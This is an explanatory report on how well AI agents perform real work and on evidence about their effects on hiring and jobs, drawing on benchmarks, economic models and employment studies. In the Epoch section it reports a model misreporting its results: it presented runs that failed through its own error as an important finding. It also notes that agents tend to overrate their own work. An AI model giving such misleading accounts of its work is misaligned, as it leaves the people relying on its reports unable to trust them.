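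Newer models have done much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, up from 4.17% for the previous leader. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), citing comparisons published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In about a year, the best score rose from one project in 40 to about two in five.

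Both better models and a more generous test setup contributed to the increase. In the first round, described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents could spend at most $30 per project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism helped, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The center hasn't published a comparison that separates the effects of the new setup and the new models.

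People still have to do the evaluating. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work that agents are still bad at.

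### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use tasks that people had packaged for a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, instead used its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one Epoch researcher gave agents three tasks that staff had done, and the agents failed all three. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to five categories of work, including designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Their scores are the share of rubric items they met, judged by the standards that Epoch applies to its staff.

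Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

Some of the errors were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An employee who read only the summary might have believed the claim. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart so cluttered that its point was unclear, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that required judgement.

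Newer models didn't change the overall conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees. The scores come from one small organisation, Epoch, whose work is unusual, so they may not apply to an accounts department. But Epoch's staff know exactly what they need from each task, which most outside graders don't.

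### Why predictions and trials differ

The trial results differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from the predictions. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve video, sound or 3D design. Project length is a less likely explanation. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but their success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects took freelancers longer. For example, a model might fail to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but finish hours' worth of coding in minutes.

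Predictions can be too high because they leave out context. An O*NET task is a single sentence, and a rater can easily imagine a model doing it with all the necessary information. A clerk may know that one supplier's invoices always contain the same mistake, or that the finance director wants to hold a payment until a dispute is over. If nobody has written this down, no tool can retrieve it. GDPval mostly doesn't test for this problem, because its requests include the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

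Both tests also leave out work with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require talking to people or using proprietary software, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that involves dealing with the client or a team. So an agent could score 100% on both and still be unable to do the clerk's job.

Missing tools can make a trial's results too pessimistic. A task is labeled E2 on the assumption that someone has built suitable software for it, but in a trial the agent has only the tools the designers provide. An agent that fails in a general-purpose desktop might succeed with a direct connection to the company's accounting system. More access isn't always enough, though. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it could control the screen.

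The two methods also require different things of the model. A task is exposed if a person with the software can finish it in half the time, and that person can correct the model's work. On the Remote Labor Index, nobody corrects it, so work that would be good enough to make a task exposed can still fail.

GDPval's averages show roughly how much correction the first standard allows. Half of the expert's 404 minutes is 202. GPT-5's time and the review take about 114 of those, which leaves 88 minutes for repairs. If the draft needs an hour of repairs, the task still takes less than half the time, even though a client would have rejected the draft. If it needs three hours, the task isn't exposed by the rubric's definition, although the expert still saves nearly two hours. A rubric score such as Epoch's 65% is not enough to tell these cases apart, because the missing 35% might be a few labels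 on a chart or an experiment that has to be run again.

For the same reason, a rising score may have little effect on who does the work until the result is good enough to use without repairs. Hong and colleagues dropped one task from their trial, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out a task that the models can already do.

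## How embedded models displace existing work

An employer can hire fewer people long before a model can do anyone's whole job. If an agent enters invoices for a department of ten clerks, the department may manage with nine. Job advertisements and payroll records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some US employers have cut back on hiring, mainly of young and junior staff. Researchers disagree about how much of the reduction is due to AI.

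### The task model

Most economists who study this question use a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and later papers. In the model, producing anything takes many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. The demand for labour is the total wage bill:

wage bill = Y × s

Y is the value of output and s is the share of it that goes to workers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits into three effects:

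change in ln(wage bill) = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The productivity effect is the change in ln Y. Automation makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The displacement effect lowers s by moving tasks from people to machines, and the reinstatement effect raises it by creating new tasks for people. For a whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo add further terms, such as one for growth in industries that pay a larger or smaller share to workers.

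A hypothetical invoice-processing industry earns $100 million a year and pays $60 million of it to workers. Agents take over tasks that had earned workers $12 million. Lower prices then bring in 10% more income, and some people get new work checking entries that agents flag as doubtful.

| Stage | Output ($ million) | Workers' share | Wage bill ($ million) | Change in ln(wage bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
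| Before agents | 100 | 60% | 60.0 | – |
| Displacement | 100 | 48% | 48.0 | −0.223 |
| Productivity | 110 | 48% | 52.8 | +0.095 |
| Reinstatement | 110 | 51% | 56.1 | +0.061 |

The three changes add up to −0.067, a fall of about 6.5%. Without the new tasks, output would have had to rise by 25% to restore the original wage bill. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the general result that automation always reduces labour's share of output but can raise or lower total demand for labour.

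A mediocre agent can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If agents take over tasks that people were paid $12 million to do, and cost 80% as much, they save $2.4 million, and prices can't fall far. If they cost 5% as much, they save $11.4 million. The displacement is the same in both cases, but the larger saving leaves much more room for growth.

Borri and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Hampole and others, which found that AI reduced demand for the tasks it could do, but that growth at the firms adopting it and workers moving to other tasks offset much of the effect on employment.

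### Why lost work can appear as fewer openings

A company with 100 clerks, 15 of whom leave each year, has to hire 15 replacements to stay the same size. If agents reduce the number of clerks it needs to 95, it hires only ten. Openings fall by a third and employment by 5%, and nobody loses a job. If only ten clerks leave because other employers are also hiring less, the company hires five.

Employers have good reasons to hire less rather than lay people off, since layoffs cost money, damage morale and lose experienced staff. But hiring less hurts job seekers, especially those looking for a first job. This harm is also hard to see, because no one can identify who would have been hired.

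The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI rose after 2019 relative to other workers, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding jobs in those occupations. Workers continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. The starting date suggests that AI isn't the only reason for the rise.

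### Tool calls and job postings

Borri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on agents, because they measured tool calls. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models through one API, records whether a model ends its response by calling a tool. The researchers count all tokens associated with such a response as agentic.

| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Share from responses ending in a tool call |
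|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Token counts overstate how common agents are, because agents' requests are long. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks used about two thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of the requests, as estimated from the average length of each kind of request.

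The OpenRouter data are anonymous, so Borri and colleagues couldn't see which companies used agents. They inferred each company's exposure from its share price instead, with the regression

r = α + βF + γm + ε

Here r is the return on the company's shares in a given week, m is the return on the whole stock market (both in excess of the return on a safe investment), F is that week's growth in agentic tokens, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The regression uses 26 weeks of data to find the best-fitting values of β and γ. The company's exposure is β, which the researchers call its agentic beta.

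F typically swings by about 36 percentage points (one standard deviation). If a company's shares gain an extra 0.5%, after allowing for the market, in weeks when agentic tokens grow 36 points faster than usual, its β is 0.5/36, or about 0.014. A high β therefore suggests that investors expect the company to benefit from agents, perhaps by selling them or using them in place of staff, not that agents threaten its business.

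To check whether β was related to AI agents, the researchers searched companies' later reports to US regulators. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned AI agents in the following six months when describing their business and results. A company whose β was one standard deviation higher was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention them.

They then compared β with job postings from Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements. Their sample covers 34.8 million US postings from 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries. They measured posting growth by comparing the monthly average over the next three, six or nine months with the average over the previous three. The table shows how much lower this growth was for a company with a β one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for industry and for characteristics such as size and past sales growth.

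| Months ahead | Throughout the sample | After the release of Claude Code 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87% | 3.38% |
| 6 | 2.11% | 4.73% |
| 9 | 3.20% | 4.33% |

The three-month differences could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. The last column comes from a separate test based on the release of a new version of Anthropic's coding agent on September 29, 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's β three days before the release so that later share prices couldn't affect it. Companies with high and low β had similar posting growth in the months before the release, but the high-β companies had lower growth in every month afterwards, up to June 2026.

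Agents seem to matter more than AI in general. The researchers also calculated each company's exposure to overall AI use, based on total tokens, spending and the number of users. When the regression included both measures, only exposure to agents predicted lower posting growth. In that regression, the difference over six months after the release was 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 at an average company.

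The decline was mostly in junior jobs. The next table gives the six-month change in postings associated with a one-standard-deviation higher β, again controlling for general exposure to AI.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | The comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Senior job title | −0.39% | −4.54% |
| At least six years' experience required | +1.49% | −4.87% |
| Applicant expected to use AI tools | −0.17% | −5.23% |

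None of the figures in the middle column is clearly different from zero. The estimate for jobs that mention AI tools is particularly uncertain because those jobs were only 2.3% of postings.

Advertised wages didn't fall. Over six months they grew 0.60% more at companies with a higher β, a difference that could easily be chance. But these wages are averaged over all the postings that gave a salary, and a company's average tends to rise when it advertises fewer junior jobs, even if it offers no one more money. Pay for particular jobs could therefore have fallen even though the average didn't.

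### Did agents cause the fall in postings?

A fall in job postings can mean a much smaller percentage fall in employment. A company with 1,000 employees that replaces 20% of them each year hires about 100 people in six months. If every posting leads to one hire, 4.73% fewer postings means about five fewer hires, or 0.5% of the workforce. Postings can also overstate hiring, because employers sometimes advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

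The measure of exposure is also indirect. Investors were presumably reacting to news about agents, not to OpenRouter's token counts, and there was plenty of other news in the same weeks. For the test around the Claude Code release, β comes from share prices between roughly April and September 2025, when agentic tokens were still a small part of the total. Agentic tokens rose from 0.60 trillion in April to 1.51 trillion in May and fell to 0.82 trillion in June, swings that a few large users could have caused.

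Random errors in β would tend to hide a relationship with postings instead of creating one. A more serious problem is that something else may have driven both share prices and hiring. For example, investors may have favoured companies that were about to cut costs, and those companies might have hired fewer people with or without agents. Postings grew at similar rates across the companies before the release, so a long-standing difference between them is unlikely, but some companies' plans could still have changed that autumn.

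OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Since β depends on growth and not on the total, this is a problem only if use grew differently elsewhere. It may well have, because many of OpenRouter's users are developers who switch between models, while large listed companies can buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The pattern across jobs is harder to attribute to agents, because postings did not fall most in jobs made up of tasks that agents can do. After the release, the estimated decline was 2.80% for production, transport and warehouse jobs and 2.67% for sales and office jobs. Occupations that score high on the exposure rubric did no worse than the others. Among industries, the estimated decline was largest in health care, at 6.71%, and close to zero in technology and telecoms, where one would expect a coding agent to have the most effect.

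Borri and colleagues see the wide spread as a sign that the effect is general. Companies that save money with agents in one department might reorganise others too, but a general hiring slowdown at these companies would look much the same. Exposure to agents also accounts for only about 1% of the variation between companies in the growth of job postings.

Another result fits both explanations. The decline was associated with exposure to closed models, such as GPT and Claude, but not with exposure to models whose weights anyone can download. Closed models were generally more capable, so they may have displaced more work. But investors also follow them more closely, so their use may track the news that moves share prices. The study is good evidence that certain companies advertised fewer junior jobs in late 2025, but weaker evidence that agents were the reason.

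### Young workers in US payroll records

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they count people with jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the version of the rubric that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software.

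From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%.

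The gap came from hiring. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. If employers had been replacing their young staff with AI, the rate should have risen. Base pay hardly changed, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have plenty of this but little of the practical knowledge that comes with experience. Data on how people use Claude support the idea. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising in those where users mainly worked with it.

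The researchers caution that none of this proves AI was the cause. The result weakens most when they compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, which narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap falls to 6 points and could be due to chance. It isn't obvious which comparison is right. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn at university, but it removes a rival explanation if the pandemic disrupted students' education and made graduates less employable.

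Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so more than a third of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain that way, because the gap kept widening for more than three years after it returned to its old level.

ADP's customers may also be unusual. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP sample over a similar period was 13.2 points. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, the discrepancy is mainly in education, health care and public administration,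 and is partly due to changes in how the survey weights its answers.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other studies have found a similar fall in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the US and UK. But SIEPR dates the start of the fall to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year, so it can't have caused a decline already under way.

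### Workplaces with and without chatbots in Denmark

Exposure scores don't measure who uses AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that hadn't.

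The March 2026 update of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that provided training and their own chatbots. The earlier version reached a similar conclusion, but the update puts more emphasis on changes that earnings and hours don't capture, such as new tasks.

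Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't reduce their total employment or their hiring of young people relative to other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if chatbots were replacing young workers, workplaces that encouraged their use should have hired fewer young people.

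Comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss effects that reach both groups. If companies use chatbots for work they once bought from an agency, the agency loses business whether or not it has adopted chatbots itself. An employer that hasn't adopted AI might also postpone hiring because it expects AI to improve.

Research on US companies points the other way. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment at firms that had begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI fell relative to other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard question whether job advertisements are a good measure of who uses AI. The two studies may also be measuring different things. A workplace that encourages staff to use a chatbot gives them an assistant, while one that hires engineers to integrate a model may be connecting it to the systems where junior staff do their work.

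### France, Canada and what executives report

Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France analysed an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 firms in France. Two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31% of those using it had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The survey left out wholesale and retail trade.

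France's Treasury (DG Trésor) sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect, because firms have made only modest use of it and too little time has passed. DG Trésor adds that the first layoffs attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and that some companies use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons. Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI could therefore overstate its effect, although the count would also miss people who were never hired.

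Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. It was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, whereas one would expect weaker growth among graduates if AI were mainly replacing the knowledge they bring.

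Mehdi and Frenette note that some of these trends began before generative AI was widely available, and that recent ones may reflect the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

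Job advertisements in Canada support this. In April 2026, advertisements for exposed occupations were still relatively weak compared with before the pandemic, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that they had moved much like other advertisements since mid-2023. Most of the relative decline therefore came before companies had agents to use. Programming may be an exception, because Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites Statistics Canada figures showing a large decline in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding.

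Employers mostly report no effect on employment so far. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI said it hadn't changed their employment, according to Signal49. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which likewise found that many firms had adopted generative AI but few had noticed much effect on employment or productivity. Such answers are useful evidence against large cuts but are less reliable for small ones, because a manager who replaced 10 of 15 departing clerks may not think of the five unfilled jobs as an effect of AI.

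### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in whom they compare, what they measure and when their data end.

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | US listed companies, by exposure inferred from share prices | June 2026 | 4.73% lower posting growth over six months |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25, by occupation's exposure | June 2026 | 19% employment shortfall |
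| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces, by chatbot adoption | December 2024 | No average effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian workers, by occupation's exposure | December 2025 | Employment generally grew in all groups |

Some of the disagreement disappears once the results are in the same units. The fall in US postings might reduce a company's workforce by half a percent in six months, which is too small for the Danish study to rule out. Large losses among young workers also have little effect on total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations therefore lowers total employment by at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%, which a study of all ages could easily miss.

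The two US studies both find that junior workers did worse, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the losses in occupations that score high on the exposure rubric, while Borri and colleagues find that the score makes no difference. If agents were the common cause, the same occupations should stand out in both studies. The occupations could still differ if share prices identify the companies that use agents best while the rubric identifies the jobs that chatbots suit best, but no one has shown this.

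Rising interest rates could have caused the weak hiring, since US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for young workers barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs. The gap also continued to widen after rates had peaked, which is a better argument against this explanation.

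Differences between countries probably explain less than one might think in Denmark's case. Hiring and firing cost employers there about as little as in the US, and a similar share of workers use chatbots, so Danish employers could have cut jobs. Canada is harder to compare because population changes and a trade dispute affected hiring there at the same time.

The Danish study covers chatbots that mostly answered questions, so it can't show how agents affect employment. Its data end in December 2024, and a month later responses ending in a tool call still accounted for only 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens. Most of the US decline also came before agents were in wide use, which limits how much of it they could have caused. By July 2025, young workers in exposed jobs were already 15% behind, but tool calls accounted for only 8.2% of OpenRouter's tokens. Agents are a more plausible cause of the 4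 points added since.

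## How embedded models create new work and change jobs

When software built on a model takes over some of a department's tasks, there can still be more work for people afterwards. Lower costs can bring in more customers. Someone has to connect the model to the company's systems, tell it what to do and check the results. Some work that used to cost more than it was worth, such as writing a small program for one team, becomes worth doing. All of this is happening at companies that use AI heavily, but most of those researchers have interviewed are also hiring less.

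### When cheaper output means more jobs

The effect of lower costs on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to prices. In a simple model, the quantity sold is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price. If the price halves, customers buy 2^ε times as much. If each unit also takes half as much labour as before, employment is multiplied by

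½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity | Quantity sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

A bookkeeping firm with 100 employees would therefore grow to 141 at an elasticity of 1.5 and shrink to 71 at an elasticity of 0.5. Demand for invoice processing is probably inelastic, since a company doesn't want more invoices just because each one costs less to handle. Demand for custom software may be elastic, because many small businesses want it but can't afford it.

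Halving the labour rarely halves the price, though. If wages make up 40% of the price and the other costs don't change, the price falls only to 0.8 of its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 0.8^(−1.5) = 1.40 times as much, so employment falls to 1.40 / 2 = 0.70 of its old level. Employment would rise only if the elasticity were above 3.1, and that threshold is higher once the firm pays for the model.

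Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, reports that employment at the heaviest users of AI rose by around 10% in their first two years of using it. Some of these firms may have grown by taking customers from competitors, which an industry as a whole can't do as easily. Companies that were already growing may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

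### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best historical evidence on new work comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which it uses to classify the jobs people report. The researchers compared successive editions to find added titles, such as wind turbine technician. They estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

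They also used patents to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from inventions that automate its tasks. Occupations affected by the first kind gained more new job titles, while automation slowed the growth of new titles. Since about 1980, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than it did before, but the other inventions haven't raised it any more than they used to. New work has also moved away from middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, towards well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, badly paid service jobs.

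The 60% figure may overstate how much work is new, because a new title can be a new name for old work or a narrower specialty within it. The change also took 78 years. At a steady rate, new work would have replaced about 1.2% of the remaining old work each year. Agents that took over a tenth of office tasks in five years would exceed that rate.

The pattern may not continue, mainly because language models can do some of the new tasks they create, which earlier machines couldn't. A wind turbine can't repair itself, so building turbines created work for technicians. But a language model can write instructions for another model and check its output, so people may not keep those tasks for long.

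Job titles could also fail to show much of the change. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which they go on to do regularly with AI. If those tasks become permanent responsibilities, the job gets broader but the title stays the same.

### What happens when staff get an assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most, as Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) also notes. With the assistant, workers who had been in the job for two months did as well as those who had been there for more than six months without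 it.

At that rate, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). People don't usually contact customer support more often just because it costs the company less, so the company would need to offer more support or gain customers to keep everyone busy.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports the randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 organisations. According to Frontier, workers who used it spent about two hours less a week on email (5% of a 40-hour week), but the researchers found no wider change in how people divided their time between tasks. The trial lasted only six months, and the J-curve theory predicts larger changes only once employers reorganise the work.

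Frontier also describes two experiments on more open-ended work. In one, at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well at developing new product ideas as two-person teams without it. In the other, 758 consultants finished tasks suited to AI 25.1% faster when they used it. On a task the researchers picked because the AI was bad at it, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Checking a model's work therefore takes skill, and even these highly educated consultants often failed at it.

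Programming shows how checking can become a larger part of a job. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their data covered 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Both AI assistants and agents made people more productive at coding, but without matching changes in software output or employment. For agents, the reason was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the team accepts it. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

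In an invented example, a code change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, so an engineer with 40 hours can complete eight a week. An agent cuts the engineer's writing time to one hour, but its code takes an hour and a half to review. Each change now takes 2.5 hours, and the engineer completes 16 a week. Writing is four times as fast, but output has only doubled, and reviewing has risen from 20% to 60% of the engineer's time.

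### Anthropic's interviews with its customers

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Working with AI* described how 58 US companies were using its model Claude, based on 66 interviews with people who worked there. The companies included startups, manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the report's percentages don't describe the whole economy.

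Most of the benefits went to the employers. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest. One executive found that AI saved staff ten hours a week, which they wouldn't disclose because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

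According to Faisal, about half of the uses that raised output let companies do more of their existing work or do it faster. The other half improved products and services or created new ones. These uses are more likely to create jobs, though companies can launch products without adding staff.

Many employees with no technical training had built their own software. A former airport operations manager built a program to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed before, built one to monitor filtration rates. According to Huxiu, Claude told them that the language they were using was called Python. The researchers could classify around 100 of these programs. Four fifths automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and one fifth replaced existing software.

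These programs are an example of work that used to cost too much, since no company would have paid a developer to write most of them. But they need upkeep, and the person who made one may leave or be unable to repair it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out the cost.

AI also made work for other people, not all of it useful. At one firm, an enthusiastic user sent the IT team seven pages of instructions that Claude had written. Staff called such messages "Claude grenades" because they took seconds to send and far longer to understand. In another case, a chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Correcting such work takes time and only compensates for other people's carelessness.

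Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, but only two described eliminating a position and laying off the person in it. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

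Contractors did worse than employees. Huxiu reports that nine companies had cut back on contractors for software development, customer service, legal work or similar jobs. Faisal says offshore contractors were particularly affected, so some of the lost work would appear in other countries' statistics rather than in US payroll data.

The most valuable uses involved reorganising jobs. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to tasks that were holding up the rest of the work, such as reviewing code or deciding which customers to pursue. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of this as moving people "toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". Staff may have to move again when the next model comes out. Cawley also reports that employees can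 feel watched when managers push AI on them. This is likely because, as Huxiu reports, some supervisors used AI-written reports on workload and error rates to ask people why they had slowed down.

Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census" because Anthropic sells the product it was asking about. The sample left out companies that tried Claude and gave up on it, and people who had argued for buying it may have exaggerated the benefits. The finding on hiring is less suspect than the rest, since reduced hiring is awkward publicity for Anthropic. Neely also points out that the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors much the same in October. But managers may credit AI for hiring cuts they would have made anyway, so "two thirds" is a count of what people said, not of the jobs AI prevented.

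### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In one of two studies of its own employees, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that without Claude they wouldn't have done 27% of the work they used it for, such as building dashboards, writing documentation and exploring ideas that might lead nowhere. They also estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work was about 16% of everything they did, if both estimates are accurate. They may well be inaccurate, since Anthropic cites research by the nonprofit METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

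More than half of the people surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. By the second study, agents were doing much more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so agents didn't necessarily do six times as much. But employees did produce more code, close more sales and process more contracts per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

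Human attention now limits how much agents can do. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the agent was working for the other 20%, doubling its speed would shorten a session by only 10%, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40%. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

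Employees responded by building tools to keep track of agents and monitor their work, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, though these figures don't measure the share of working time spent on it. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth and from hiring more non-technical staff, but technical staff who didn't manage anyone also spent 16% more time in meetings.

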